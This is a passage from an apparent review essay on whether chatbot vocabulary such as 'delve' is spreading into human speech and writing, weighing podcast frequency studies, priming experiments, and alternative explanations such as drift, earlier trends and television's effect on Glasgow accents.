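where f_before and f_after are the numbers of times it occurred. A word that occurred ten times in each period gets a weight of 5. Weights stop at 20, which keeps a common word such as "significant" from dominating the average.

The average log-ratio was 0.210, a rise of about 23 percent (p < 0.001). Five of the words rose significantly ("surpass", "boast", "strategically", "align" and "significant") and two fell significantly ("crucial" and "realm").

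The baseline consisted of synonyms of the target words, such as "explore", "investigate" and "examine" for "delve". If podcasters had simply begun to talk in a more learned way, the synonyms should have become more frequent too. Of the 87 synonyms that occurred, 42 rose in frequency and 45 fell. Their average log-ratio was 0.033, an increase of about 3 percent, which is compatible with no change.

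Yakura and colleagues deliberately excluded synonyms of the target word from their comparison words. Unlike "Mars" or "dose", a synonym shares the target's subject matter and formality. But if speakers replace "examine" with "delve into", use of the synonym falls for the same reason that use of the target rises, and the gap between them exaggerates the effect. "Examine" fell from 13.9 to 9.5 uses per million words, and "investigate" from 27.7 to 20.7. "Delve" gained only 1.4 uses per million, though, so it can't account for more than a small part of the decline in those two words. If "delve" and its synonyms count as variants of one expression, the share of "delve" rose from about 2.1 to 3.5 percent.

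The baseline also contains words that models favor. "Notable", "pivotal", "showcase" and "crucial" are both targets and synonyms of other targets. "Innovative" and "thorough" are among the 36 words with the highest GPT scores, and "capabilities" and "valuable" are among the eight that Geng, Chen and colleagues counted in conference talks. "Capability" rose by 82 percent, probably because people on science podcasts had begun to talk about what AI systems can do, and this raises the baseline. Declines in "valuable" and "crucial" lower it. Because of this overlap, the figure of 0.033 doesn't represent words unaffected by chatbots.

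### How much rests on a few podcasts

"Delve" rose by 47 percent in these podcasts, close to the 44 percent in the larger study. But the word was rare, rising from 2.93 to 4.30 uses per million words, or from roughly 30 uses before 2022 to 50 after. That is about one use in every 20 episodes before 2022 and one in every 14 afterwards. By a rough calculation, chance would produce a difference of that size about one time in ten, so the rise is not statistically significant.

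Taking the same number of episodes from each show was meant to give each show equal influence in both periods, but the episodes changed in length. *Lex Fridman* supplied 2.25 million words before 2022 and 3.61 million after, so its share of all the words grew from about 21 to 31 percent. If nobody on the other 16 podcasts ever said "delve", and Fridman and his guests said it at a constant rate, the word's overall frequency would still rise by 46 percent, almost all of the observed rise. Under the less extreme assumption that people on his show said it three times as often as people on the others, the show's larger share of the words would produce a rise of 14 percent, leaving more of the observed rise to explain.

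A change in the mix of shows can't explain all of the increases, because it could raise a word's frequency by 46 percent at most, and the frequencies of "surpass" and "boast" more than doubled. For it to produce the average rise of 23 percent, people on Fridman's show would have to use the target words nearly six times as often as people on the other shows. Anderson and colleagues could settle the matter by calculating the change within each show and then averaging across shows.

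The statistical test treats each use of a word as independent, but a guest who likes "align" may say it ten times in an hour. Words also vary more than the test assumes, since about a quarter of the synonyms changed by more than 30 percent, some up and some down. A cruder check is to count how many target words rose, regardless of the size of the change, and 14 of 20 did. If each word independently had an even chance of rising, 14 or more would rise about 6 percent of the time.

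Anderson and colleagues acknowledge several of these problems. They say a larger dataset would be better, and that the rise in "align" may come from discussions about aligning AI with human values. They concede that some episodes contain scripted advertisements and that hosts may prepare their questions, but they expect these to make up a small fraction of the talk. Since they had no estimate of what would have happened without ChatGPT, they can't tell whether chatbots started the rise or amplified an existing trend.

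### Where the two podcast studies disagree

Seven words that rose clearly against their synthetic controls in the larger study were also among the 20 targets in the smaller one. The table gives their uses per million words in the 17 podcasts:

| Word | Before 2022 | After 2022 | Significant change |
|---|---|---|---|
| surpass | 1.47 | 3.53 | yes |
| boast | 0.82 | 1.98 | yes |
| delve | 2.93 | 4.30 | no |
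| meticulous | 0.46 | 1.03 | no |
| showcase | 1.37 | 1.46 | no |
| groundbreaking | 3.20 | 1.89 | no |
| crucial | 19.05 | 14.37 | yes |

Four of the seven words became substantially more common in both studies, which is better evidence for those words than either study alone. "Showcase" hardly changed in the 17 podcasts. "Groundbreaking" and "crucial" became less common there, and "crucial" is used often enough that its decline is unlikely to be due to chance.

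The different periods may explain part of this. Yakura and colleagues estimated the change in trend up to May 2024, while the later episodes in the smaller study run into 2025, when people may have begun to avoid words they associated with chatbots. The studies also used different baselines. Yakura and colleagues compared each word with a synthetic control, so a word could become rarer and still be above its control if the comparison words became rarer faster, whereas Anderson and colleagues compared each word only with its own earlier frequency. The smaller study also covered only 17 shows, compared with 38,294 in the larger collection, so a change in the guests or subjects of a few shows could affect the frequency of even a fairly common word.

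## Experiments on whether people pick up a chatbot's wording

The podcast studies cover hundreds of thousands of episodes, but they can't show whether a particular speaker picked up "delve" from a chatbot. An experiment can make that connection because the researchers randomly assign the words each participant encounters.

### Alignment between speakers

People in conversation tend to reuse each other's words and sentence structures, which psychologists call alignment. In an example from *Timing in Conversation*, when one person calls a shoe a "loafer", the other often does too.

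Psychologists have two main explanations for why people adopt a conversation partner's wording, and both may be right. Susan Brennan and Herbert Clark argued in 1996 that partners tacitly agree on what to call a thing. *Who Accommodates Whom?* (Chen, Guan and Jeong, 2026) summarizes the finding that such agreements last through a conversation but don't transfer to new partners. Martin Pickering and Simon Garrod argued in 2004 that people adopt wording mostly automatically, because hearing a word such as "loafer" makes it easier to retrieve for a while, whoever said it. A student who picked up "delve" from a chatbot would stop saying it after the chat if only the first explanation were right, but could carry it into the next conversation if the second is.

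Alignment extends to sentence structure. In an experiment that Kathryn Bock published in 1986, participants repeated a sentence aloud and then described a picture. Some repeated "A rock climber sold an undercover agent some cocaine", and others repeated "A rock climber sold some cocaine to an undercover agent". *Grammatical Representations of the Verb Phrase in Mandarin Chinese* explains that those who had repeated the first version were more likely to say "the man is reading the boy a story" than "reading a story to the boy". Because the picture was unrelated to the sentence, the participants were reusing its structure and not its words, which is called structural priming.

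Holly Branigan and colleagues found that people align their sentence structure more with a partner they believe is a computer than with one they believe is human. They proposed that this happens because people adapt more to a partner who seems less able to understand them. Modern chatbots understand most of what people type, so the extra alignment may have disappeared.

The conversations in *Accommodation Goes Both Ways* suggest that people pick up a chatbot's wording. The study measured how much more likely people were to use a word right after their partner had used it. For common nouns, the increase was 14 percentage points when the partner was ChatGPT and 10 to 13 points when it was a person. For small grammatical words such as "the" and "of", it was 3.5 points with ChatGPT and 2.0 to 3.6 with a person. Some of this repetition only reflects a shared topic, since two people discussing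 a printer will both say "printer".

*How desirable is alignment between LLMs and linguistically diverse human users?* (2025) reports that people align more with a speaker who has addressed them than with one they have only overheard. A chatbot's reply may therefore influence a reader's wording more than the same sentences on a web page would.

### The picture game

Yakura and colleagues tested word choice in an experiment that accompanies their podcast study. They registered their plan before collecting data and recruited 500 people through Prolific, a website for online studies. They excluded four people with color vision deficiency, leaving 496.

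Each participant played 12 rounds of a guessing game with a GPT-4o chatbot. In each round the screen showed six pictures, the chatbot described one in writing, and the participant tried to pick it. The participant then learned which picture was correct and described it aloud. Every description mentioned an object, an action and a quality, and the researchers had told the chatbot which of two synonyms to use for each. Some participants read "mug" and others "cup", some "fix" and others "repair", some "glossy" and others "shiny". Each participant saw nine such words, four times each.

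Every participant played with a chatbot, so the comparison was between those whose chatbot said "mug" and those whose chatbot said "cup". The word was assigned at random, so a difference between the two groups must come from the chatbot's wording.

After the game, participants spent three minutes on arithmetic and pattern puzzles. They then described three new pictures aloud, without the chatbot, for an imagined person who would have to find them in a later game. Finally, they saw nine pictures, each with both synonyms beside it, and chose the word they would rather use.

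| Stage | Chatbot's word | Other synonym |
|---|---|---|
| Describing pictures during the game | 61% | 17% |
| Describing new pictures after the puzzles | 58% | 23% |
| Choosing between the two words | 63% | 37% |

The first two rows don't add up to 100 percent because some descriptions contained neither word or both. After the puzzles, the gap between the two words was still 36 percentage points before rounding, with a 95 percent interval of 33 to 38. The effect held for nouns, verbs and adjectives.

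The gap is larger than the shift from people's usual habits, because the chatbot pushed the two groups in opposite directions. People who had read neither word would probably have used each about 40 percent of the time, halfway between 58 and 23. If so, the chatbot raised the use of the word it used by about 18 points and lowered the use of the other by the same amount.

The effect was also smaller when participants could see both words. They picked the chatbot's word 63 percent of the time in the final choice, but used it in roughly 72 percent of the new descriptions that contained one of the two synonyms. Part of the effect is probably that the chatbot's word came to mind first. When asked whether they had noticed anything about the chatbot's language, only 15 of the 496 participants mentioned its vocabulary, so most people were not copying it on purpose.

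The experiment is good evidence that people use a chatbot's words in their own speech for at least a few minutes after talking with it. Yakura and colleagues interpret this as entrenchment, in which repeated use strengthens a word in long-term memory. But people might also reuse a word after three minutes just because it is fresh in their minds, and the researchers acknowledge that a single session captures only an early signal. Nobody tested the participants again a day or a month later.

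The experiment also didn't test conversation with other people. Participants spoke to an imagined stranger who never answered, while a real one might have said "cup" and led them to use that word again. Addressing the stranger instead of the chatbot reduced the gap only from 44 points to 36, which is evidence against the idea that participants used the words just because of an agreement with the chatbot.

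"Delve" differs from "mug" in ways that could make uptake harder. Most English speakers already use both "mug" and "cup", and neither makes them sound more educated. A speaker who says "delve into" instead of "look into" sounds more formal, and perhaps like a machine. The participants also said the words themselves during the game, which someone who only reads "delve" does not do. This could matter because people tend to repeat their own earlier wording as well as their partner's.

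The game also exposed people to particular words far more often than ordinary reading does. GPT-3.5 used "delves" about once per 5,500 words in scientific abstracts. Even at that rate, a person who reads 1,000 model-written words a day would need about three weeks to see the word four times.

### After the assistant is gone

Researchers could test whether months of chatbot use change a person's style by giving one of two groups a writing assistant, later taking it away, and comparing the vocabulary and grammar of what both groups then write. No published experiment seems to have done this. The closest ones took an assistant away but measured something other than vocabulary and grammar.

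Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *When ChatGPT is gone*, followed 61 students for a week. Each day the students listed creative uses for an everyday object, such as a brick, and solved a practical problem, such as finding new functions for virtual-reality glasses. On the first and last days everyone worked alone. On the five days in between, 31 students had ChatGPT and 30 did not. A month later, all of them listed uses for a sponge without help.

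The students with ChatGPT had better ideas while they were using it, but most of this advantage disappeared when they lost access. Their ideas remained more alike than the other students' ideas. Liu and colleagues measured similarity with a program that represents the meaning of a sentence as a list of numbers and gives two sentences a higher score the closer their meanings are. On the first day, the average similarity was 0.35 in the group that would get ChatGPT and 0.36 in the other group. A month after the experiment, it was 0.39 and 0.33.

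The score is a poor measure of style, because "scrub the dishes" and "clean some plates" would score as nearly the same. Students who had watched ChatGPT list uses for objects may have remembered the kinds of uses it suggested and described them in their own words. The groups were also small, and each student's answers count in many of the comparisons, so a few students with similar ideas could raise the average.

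*PAUSE* (2026), a paper on reliance on AI tools, describes two more experiments. In one, people who worked from frameworks written by a model produced a narrower range of ideas, even after they stopped using the frameworks. In the other, researchers at the MIT Media Lab recorded the brain activity of 54 people writing essays. Those who used ChatGPT showed weaker connections between brain regions, though this doesn't show that their sentences had changed. Some effects lingered when they later wrote alone. According to Scientific American's *Does Using ChatGPT Change Your Brain Activity?*, only 18 people took part in that stage, and they were rewriting essays on topics they had already covered.

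Two other studies measured people's writing, but only soon after exposure. Fortune (2025) reports that in a study at Swinburne University of Technology, participants' Facebook Marketplace listings averaged 33 characters, and 87 characters after they had seen listings by ChatGPT. They may have been copying the length of the example, and a long listing by a person might have had the same effect.

In the randomized trial in *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, people who only asked a model for advice, or used it like a search engine, wrote essays more like those of people without a model than those of heavy users. So reading a model's text while writing seems to change an essay much less than letting the model write it. The comparison is imperfect because participants probably chose how heavily to use the model, and the measure again captured content more than wording.

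### Sentence structure

The best evidence on grammar comes from a study of Google Translate, a translation program rather than a chatbot. The study concerns a structure that is common in chatbot text. English speakers can say "the cover of the book" or "the book cover", while Portuguese has only the first pattern. Language models tend to stack nouns, so their text leans toward the second.

Resende, Carl and colleagues (2023), in *Investigating syntactic priming cumulative effects in MT-human interaction*, tested 30 Brazilians who were living in Dublin and learning English. Participants first translated 20 Portuguese sentences aloud without help, and 28 percent of their answers followed the "book cover" pattern. Then, before describing each new picture, they put two Portuguese sentences through Google Translate and repeated the translations aloud. The translations nearly always used the "book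 cover" pattern, and participants used it in 54.7 percent of their own picture descriptions. The more often they had used it, the more likely they were to use it again. In an earlier experiment by the same group, participants still preferred the pattern the next day.

Some of the rise may come from a change in the task. In the first part, participants saw a Portuguese sentence with the "cover of the book" order, which would have encouraged them to use that order in English. In the second, they described a picture using three English words printed above it. No group did the second part without Google Translate, so the study can't separate its effect from that of the task change. Learners also have more room to change than native speakers, who have used both patterns since childhood.

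Evidence from real chats is weaker. Chen and colleagues compared users' sentence patterns with ChatGPT's in 500 conversations. Users' sentences were slightly more like the chatbot's in the same conversation than like sentences from a random conversation, but the resemblance did not grow over the first ten exchanges. In 1,319 conversations, only users' use of "I" and "you" moved steadily toward the chatbot's. Even this may not all be imitation, because people also say "I" less as a telephone conversation goes on.

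No experiment appears to have tested whether people keep a chatbot's sentence structures for weeks. Research on structural priming suggests they might, because its effects accumulate. *TelePriming sentence production in aphasia* cites studies in which priming survived several unrelated sentences and grew over repeated sessions. Resende and colleagues cite another in which it built up in patients with Korsakoff's syndrome, a severe memory disorder, so people don't need to remember the earlier sentences. Rare structures also have a stronger effect than common ones. In English, for example, hearing a passive sentence changes what people say next more than hearing an active one does.

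Blythe and Croft's updating rule has the same property, because each encounter with a form moves a person's rate of using it a fraction ε of the way toward 100 percent. The rate rises by 0.9ε for someone who uses the form 10 percent of the time, but by only 0.1ε for someone who uses it 90 percent of the time.

In the Google Translate study, nearly every example followed one pattern, so the influence toward that pattern was strong. In daily life, a chatbot is one source of language among many. If a student and everyone around her use "the error rate" rather than "the rate of error" 30 percent of the time, and a chatbot that supplies a fifth of the language she encounters does so 60 percent of the time, her use would drift to 36 percent.

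The rise is only six points, and it would fade if she stopped using chatbots. Heavy users should shift more than light users and use the competing structure less. The change should be easiest to see in structures that people seldom use and models use often, such as GPT-4o's participial clauses.

### Chatbots that adapt to the user

Chatbots also adapt to their users' wording, and more strongly than users adapt to theirs. In *Accommodation Goes Both Ways*, the chance that ChatGPT would use a common noun rose by 44 percentage points after the user had used it, about three times the increase for users. For small grammatical words, ChatGPT's increase was about twice that of users. ChatGPT adapted more than its users did in all eight languages tested. Chen and colleagues found that GPT-4o adapted most in its first reply and then stayed at a steady level.

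This is partly because a model predicts each word from the whole conversation so far, including the user's messages. Kandra, Demberg and Koller (2025), in *LLMs syntactically adapt their language use to their conversational partner*, had copies of GPT-4o with different assigned personalities talk to each other. The odds that a grammatical structure used by one copy had already appeared in its partner's messages were about 22 percent higher when both came from the same conversation than when they came from unrelated ones. For people talking on the telephone, the figure was about 26 percent.

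*Instruction-Tuned Models Locally Produce More Syntactic Overlap* (Eberstadt, July 2026) compared how much models and people repeat the grammar of the line they are replying to. It used 707 short English dialogues in which models had replaced some of one speaker's lines. The replacements came from *Do language models accommodate their users?* (2025), which had found that models often adapt to a conversation's style more than people do. Eberstadt broke each line into grammatical rules, such as "a noun phrase can be an article and a noun", and counted how many rules from the previous line reappeared in the reply. The person's original reply was the baseline.

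Eight of the 16 models were raw text predictors, and the other eight were post-trained versions of them. Every post-trained model repeated more of the previous line's rules than the person had, with odds 1.5 to 2.2 times as high. The raw models repeated them at close to the human rate.

But longer and more complex replies contain more rules, so they overlap more with any line, even one from an unrelated conversation. When Eberstadt compared replies with equal amounts of structure, the odds for five post-trained models fell to between 1.2 and 1.7 times those for people, and the other three no longer had higher odds than people. The raw models now had odds 2.0 to 2.5 times as high as people's. Post-training thus seems to make replies longer and more complex rather than make models copy more. The figures may differ for ordinary chats because the dialogues came from websites for English learners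 and replies were limited to 40 tokens.

The total overlap still matters to users, because they read the repeated structures whatever the cause. Suppose a student always writes "whilst". Most people she talks to say "while", which gradually pulls her toward that word. A chatbot that repeats her "whilst" doesn't have this effect, so the larger its share of her conversation, the longer her habit is likely to last. If the chatbot used "whilst" even more often than she did, her habit would grow stronger.

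The same echo would weaken the pull of a chatbot's own preferences. Let m be the share of places in which a model uses "delve" by default, and suppose that its replies move a fraction a of the way toward the user's share x. The replies then contain the word in (1 − a)m + ax of the places, and by Blythe and Croft's rule the user's average change per encounter is

ε(1 − a)(m − x)

If a model shifts its wording a quarter of the way toward its user's, its influence on the user's wording is a quarter weaker, and if it copies the user completely, it has no influence. Nobody has measured how far models shift toward their users in how they use "delve". In the picture game, the researchers prevented this shift by telling the chatbot to keep saying "mug" even to a participant who kept saying "cup". An ordinary chatbot might have switched, so the experiment probably overstates how much people adopt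 a chatbot's wording when both sides adapt.

Short messages give a chatbot little wording to repeat, though. In the conversations that Chen and colleagues studied, the median user message was 18 tokens long and the median reply was 271. A student who types "causes of the war?" will get an answer mostly in the model's own words.

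## Why a change is hard to trace to one technology

People said "delve" more often in science podcasts after ChatGPT's release, and players of the picture game kept using a chatbot's words for at least a few minutes. The game shows that a chatbot can influence speech, but not that chatbots caused the rise in the podcasts. The argument's fourth premise is that nothing else caused the rise. The main alternative explanations are a trend that began earlier, new subjects, a change in who writes or speaks, other media, people copying one another, and chance.

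### Words that were already rising

Suppose people used a word 10 times per million words in 2022, and its use had been growing by 10 percent a year. If that growth had continued, they would have used it 10 × 1.1³, or 13.3, times per million in 2025. If researchers observe 16, its use has risen 60 percent since 2022 but is 16/13.3 − 1, or 20 percent, above the old trend.

The excess depends heavily on the estimate of earlier growth:

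| Earlier growth per year | Expected after three years | Excess if researchers observe 16 |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10.0 | 60% |
| 5% | 11.6 | 38% |
| 10% | 13.3 | 20% |
| 15% | 15.2 | 5% |
| 17% | 16.0 | 0% |

It is hard to estimate precisely how fast a rare word was growing before language models became common. The 17 podcasts that Anderson and colleagues studied contain roughly 30 uses of "delve" from before 2022. Chance alone makes a count of 30 uncertain by almost a fifth, so the data are too sparse to distinguish growth of 10 percent a year from growth of 17 percent.

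Juzek and Ward found that nearly all of the 21 overused words they studied were already becoming more common before ChatGPT, so their rise is hard to attribute to ChatGPT alone. Anderson and colleagues suggest that such words may simply have reached a phase of rapid adoption, as "touch base", "dude" and "awesome" did in the mid-2000s.

The adoption equation that Ghanbarnejad and colleagues fitted to printed books offers a partial check on whether a word's rise has a new cause. If imitation alone spreads a word, its percentage growth is b(1 − ρ) a year, where ρ is the share of people who have adopted it. This rate can only fall as the word spreads, so a word growing by 10 percent a year shouldn't speed up to 17 percent without a new influence. But the equation assumes that everyone is equally likely to meet everyone else. A word can also speed up when it moves from a small group into a larger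 one, as "touch base" did when it spread beyond business.

Chatbots may therefore have amplified a change they did not start. In the example, whatever was already spreading the word accounts for the rise from 10 to 13.3, and chatbots could account for at most the rise from 13.3 to 16. That would still be an effect of chatbots on human language, but a smaller one than the full rise from 10 to 16.

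A shared taste is harder to rule out. Suppose that in 2022 young, educated English speakers were starting to like the word "meticulous". Some of them rated chatbot answers and rewarded the word, so the chatbot learned to use it. Others recorded podcasts and said it more often, without any influence from chatbots. The word would then become more common in both chatbot answers and podcasts. Yakura and colleagues found that the more models favored a word, the more speakers increased their use of it, on average. A shared taste explains this finding as well as influence from chatbots does. The timing favors influence, because the use of these words turned upward at ChatGPT's release and not at any of 28 earlier dates, and there is no obvious reason for a shared taste to strengthen in that month.

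### New subjects and new speakers

A word also becomes more common when people have more reason to use it. "Align" rose from 18.8 to 25.6 uses per million in the 17 podcasts, or about 80 additional uses. If 16 of the roughly 660 later episodes included a discussion of aligning AI with human values, and each added five uses, they would account for the whole rise. Anderson and colleagues suggest reading such words in context, which would settle this case with fairly little work. Context would help less with "delve", because people can delve into any subject.

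Changes in meaning also mislead researchers. *Challenges in detecting evolutionary forces in language change using diachronic corpora* (Karjus, Kirby and colleagues, 2018) examines "spilled" and "spilt" in two centuries of American English. "Spilt" seemed to survive as a past tense, but most later examples were adjectives, often in the phrase "cry over spilt milk". To measure a change, researchers have to know which words can replace each other. If they count "delve into" as a share of all the expressions that could have replaced it, they are less likely to mistake a general increase in talk about research for a change in word choice.

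The mix of people whose language researchers record can change too. Suppose that 2 percent of abstracts from one group of countries contain "underscore", compared with 6 percent from another group. If the second group's share of all abstracts grows from 30 to 40 percent, the overall figure rises by an eighth, from 3.2 to 3.6 percent, although no scientist writes any differently. Even if the second group wrote every abstract, the figure would reach only 6 percent, so a shift of this kind can't explain the 28-fold excess of "delves" in biomedical abstracts. But the rises in speech are small enough for changes in the mix of speakers to matter.

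Burridge and Vaux (2026), in *Statistical physics of language change inferred from time evolving maps*, studied how migration can affect vocabulary. They used a survey with almost 100,000 responses about everyday words to map the usage of Americans born between 1950 and 2000 by birth year. On average, 6.3 percent of Americans moved to another county each year. In a simulation with only migration and unbiased copying between neighbors, the region where people call athletic shoes "sneakers" largely disappeared within 45 years, but in the survey it hardly changed. The simulation matched the survey once it included a tendency to adopt whichever word is common locally and a small bias toward particular words.

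Newcomers therefore dilute local usage and then tend to adopt it, even without media influence. But the result does not rule out such influence, because the bias term covers anything that makes one word more attractive than another. It would combine any effect of national television with the effects of prestige and ease of pronunciation.

### Editors and colleagues

Scientists learned to write like one another long before chatbots existed. Supervisors correct students' drafts, copy editors apply the same preferences to hundreds of manuscripts, and researchers imitate papers in good journals. The word "underscore" could become more common this way, but that would not easily explain why Kousha and Thelwall found that it tended to appear in the same papers as "delve" and "pivotal".

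People copy wording from one another, and since 2022 this could also have spread wording that came from chatbots. An editor who reads fifty manuscripts polished by ChatGPT may start to suggest "underscore" to authors who have never used the chatbot. If researchers treated copying as a separate cause and subtracted its effect, they would remove part of the chatbot influence they wanted to measure.

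### Testing for chance

People learn a language from the sentences they happen to encounter. If a speaker happens to hear "snuck" more often than "sneaked" one year, she may say "snuck" more often, and her friends will hear it from her. Such accidents can add up to a large change even if nobody prefers either form. Geneticists call the same process "drift" when it happens to genes, and they call a systematic advantage for one variant "selection". Some linguists also use "drift" for a change that keeps moving in one direction, which is almost the opposite.

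In *Detecting evolutionary forces in language change*, Newberry, Ahern and colleagues (2017) borrowed a test from genetics to tell the two apart. It relies on the fact that chance changes have no preferred direction and a predictable size. For each pair of neighboring periods, the test calculates

Yᵢ = (vᵢ − vᵢ₋₁) / √[2vᵢ₋₁(1 − vᵢ₋₁)(tᵢ − tᵢ₋₁)]

where vᵢ is the variant's share of uses at time tᵢ. The denominator is larger when more time has passed and when the share is near one half, because chance moves the share further in those conditions. Suppose that "snuck" gains six percentage points in ten years. Y is about 0.045 if it started at 10 percent of uses, but only 0.027 if it started at 50 percent. Under drift alone the values of Y scatter around zero, so a standard t-test of whether their average differs from zero is also a test for selection.

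Newberry and colleagues applied the test to 36 English verbs with two past-tense forms, using American texts from 1810 to 2009. It detected selection at the usual 5 percent threshold for only six. "Lit", "woke", "snuck" and "dove" were gaining on the regular forms, while "weaved" and "smelled" were gaining on the irregular ones. With 36 tests, some positives are probably false, and the team estimated that 30 percent were, or about two of the six. For the other verbs, including "burn" and "spill", chance could explain the data.

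Drift was stronger for rarer verbs, as expected, because people who seldom hear a word have less evidence of how others use it. "Delve" is rare in speech, so a modest rise in its use there needs to be checked against drift more than a rise in "significant" does. When the team simulated pure drift and grouped the results into five periods, the random series formed a neat S-shaped curve. An S-curve with only a few points is therefore weak evidence that anything other than drift changed how often a word was used.

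The study also includes a case in which technology may have changed grammar indirectly. "Dove" gained on "dived" as the verb "drive" became more common with the arrival of cars. Newberry and colleagues suggest that hearing "drove" more often made "dove" sound more natural. This explanation is plausible, but it rests on two trends coinciding, and the test detects only that something favored "dove".

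Karjus and colleagues repeated the analysis and found that the result for an individual verb often depends on how the 200 years are divided into periods. Newberry and colleagues had used periods of unequal length with about the same number of examples in each. For "light", the first period ran from 1810 to 1863 and the last from 1994 to 2009. Karjus and colleagues tried 13 ways of dividing the texts, including periods of equal length. With most of them, the test detected selection in three to seven verbs, so the general conclusion held, but the list of verbs changed. The test detected selection in "sneak" with nearly all the unequal divisions and none of the equal ones.

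In simulations of 200 years of change with a known strength of selection, the test worked well for moderate selection but often missed very strong selection, because the new form took over so fast that few periods captured the change. With the series divided into ten periods, the test missed more than 90 percent of cases at the higher strengths.

This makes the test less useful for "delve", which rose and started to fall within about three years. Yearly figures would give only a few values of Y, and those from before and after the change would affect the result in opposite ways. Monthly figures would give more values, but "delve" is too rare in most collections of speech for monthly counts to mean much.

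Guerrero Montero, Karjus and colleagues (2023), in *Reliable Detection and Quantification of Selective Forces in Language Change*, improved the method with a better approximation of drift for variants that are very rare or nearly universal. They applied it to the same 36 verbs and found consistent evidence of selection for "burned" and "spilled", which Newberry and colleagues had thought chance could explain. The results for many other verbs still varied with the length of the time periods.

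The new method can also estimate when the strength of selection changed. Guerrero Montero and colleagues tested this on five changes that the Real Academia Española, which regulates standard Spanish, made to Spanish spelling between 1763 and 1881. Using only the frequencies of old and new spellings in books, the method placed the main change within 12 years of the reform in every case, which is good for data in five-year steps.

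In two of the changes, both from 1815, writers were already rapidly abandoning the old spelling before the Academy's reform. Someone who compared only the decades before and after 1815 would have credited the Academy with changes that were well under way. Comparing English before and after November 2022 carries the same risk.

A test for selection can't identify the cause of a change. It combines the effects of social prestige, ease of pronunciation, a teacher's rule and a chatbot's habits into one number, so ruling out chance doesn't rule out any of these causes.

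### Television and accent in Glasgow

Television is the best-studied earlier case of a technology that might have changed how people speak. When broadcasting began, many people expected it to erase dialects, but this does not appear to have happened. Linguists have long accepted that viewers pick up words and catchphrases from television, but have doubted that it can change pronunciation or grammar, because viewers don't talk with it.

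Since the 1950s a few Glaswegians had been saying "fink" for "think", a pronunciation associated with working-class London. Late in the century it spread quickly among working-class teenagers in Glasgow, few of whom spent time with Londoners. One suspected cause was *EastEnders*, a television soap opera set in London that was drawing around 18 million viewers.

Stuart-Smith, Pryce and colleagues (2013), in *Television can also be a factor in language change*, analyzed the speech of adolescents from inner-city Glasgow. The project recorded 36 adolescents and 12 adults from the same district reading a word list and chatting with a friend. The adolescents also answered questions about their relatives, travel, school, music and friends, and about which programs they watched and how much they liked them.

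The team then used regressions to predict when a speaker would say "f" for "th". According to the project's final report, *Contributory factors in accent change in adolescents*, they included programs set in northern England or abroad as controls. If keen TV viewers in general said "fink" more often, these programs would also have shown a positive link. They showed no link or a negative one, whereas strong engagement with *EastEnders* was linked to saying "fink" more often, even after the team allowed for contact with relatives in England. Caring about the program was more strongly linked to pronunciation than simply watching it.

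Stuart-Smith and colleagues concluded that Glasgow teenagers' engagement with the television program *EastEnders* was "an additional accelerating factor" in the spread of pronunciations such as "fink" for "think". The position of the sound in a word and the teenagers' participation in local street culture predicted "fink" more strongly than engagement with the program did. In the University of Glasgow's *Watching television can be a factor in accent change*, Jane Stuart-Smith describes the influence of the media as weaker than that of social interaction.

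Even this modest conclusion is hard to turn into a claim about cause. Teenagers who already spoke this way may have been drawn to dramas in which other people did. When the team recorded 23 of the adolescents again a year later, an initial analysis of television habits alone found instead that those who named *EastEnders* as their favorite program now said "fink" less often. A related change, "bruvver" for "brother", was linked to television, but Stuart-Smith (2017), in *Bridging the gap(s)*, reports that the link disappeared when the analysis left out one boy. He used the "v" sound about 80 percent of the time when reading the list, while the others averaged about 10 percent.

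The project also tested how television might have its effect. In a filmed quiz show, half of the teenagers watched clips with London speech and half watched clips with Glasgow speech, then described what might happen next. Most of their consonants stayed the same, though a few speakers shifted slightly. The teenagers were poor at imitating a London accent on request, and heavier viewers of *EastEnders* liked a recording of a London accent less. They used no catchphrases from the show in their conversations. Deliberate copying and admiration for Londoners therefore look like poor explanations. Stuart-Smith suggests that "fink" already had a local association with tough, streetwise youth, and that *EastEnders* strengthened it.

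She adds that where the media appear to have influenced pronunciation or grammar, the change always seems to have been in progress already. Anderson and colleagues similarly suggest that chatbots amplify existing trends. But chatbots could have a stronger effect than television, since they respond to what people say, and word choice is easier to change than an accent. The influence of chatbots is also harder to study, because few people could list the model-written text they read last month, whereas the Glasgow team could find out fairly easily who cared about *EastEnders*.

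### Printing and standard English

Anderson and colleagues cite the historian Elizabeth Eisenstein for the view that printing promoted a standard written language. The order of events in England fits this view. William Caxton set up the country's first press in 1476, and spelling in printed books became much more uniform over the next two centuries.

Other causes besides printing also helped standardize English spelling. Government clerks had begun to favor some common spellings before Caxton, though historians disagree about how much these influenced later writers. London was growing and drawing in people from other regions, and more children were learning to read from the same kinds of books. Historians cannot observe what these causes would have done in an England without presses.

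Printers' workers chose many of the spellings in a book, whatever the author had written. Uniform spelling in print therefore came at first from the printing process and not from writers' own habits, much as a chatbot can polish a student's essay without changing how the student writes. Many people still spelled inconsistently in private letters long after printed spelling had settled, and regional accents survived centuries of printed books. The history of printing is good evidence that a technology can standardize published text, but much weaker evidence that published text soon changes speech. The effects that historians credit to printing took generations to appear.

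### No unexposed population

Isolating the effect of language models would require comparing people who encountered model-written text with similar people who did not. OpenAI released ChatGPT to most of the world on the same day, so no large English-speaking region went without it for several years and could serve as a comparison. Italy's data protection authority blocked the service in the spring of 2023, but only for about four weeks, which is too short to change vocabulary noticeably.

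People who don't use chatbots are a poor comparison group. They tend to differ from users in age, education and work, all of which affect vocabulary. They also read web pages, emails and newspaper articles that models helped to write, and they talk with people who use chatbots. If their speech shifts as a result, comparing them with users understates the effect of chatbots. The more a word spreads this way, the harder it is to trace to chatbots. Suppose chatbots raise users' rate of "delve" by 40 percent and indirectly raise non-users' rate by 15 percent. The comparison would show a difference of only about 22 percent (1.40/1.15).

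Synthetic controls and interrupted time series avoid comparing people. But chatbots may also have affected the comparison words used in a synthetic control, and an interrupted time series mixes the effect of ChatGPT with the effects of anything else that began around the same date.

### Mockery and model updates

In principle, the later fall of "delve" could provide a second test. If people used the word more because models used it often, their use should fall after models start to use it less. Models did use it less, and so did people. Anderson and colleagues report that the frequency of "delve" in PubMed abstracts fell from about 22 uses per million words in 2024 to about 15 in the first quarter of 2025.

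From early 2024, journalists and social media users pointed to "delve" as a sign that a chatbot had written something, and the word became a joke. OpenAI's models were also using it less during that year. Scientists might therefore have used the word less because chatbots no longer supplied it, because scientists now deleted it from chatbots' drafts, or because they were embarrassed to write it themselves, and the decline would look the same in each case.

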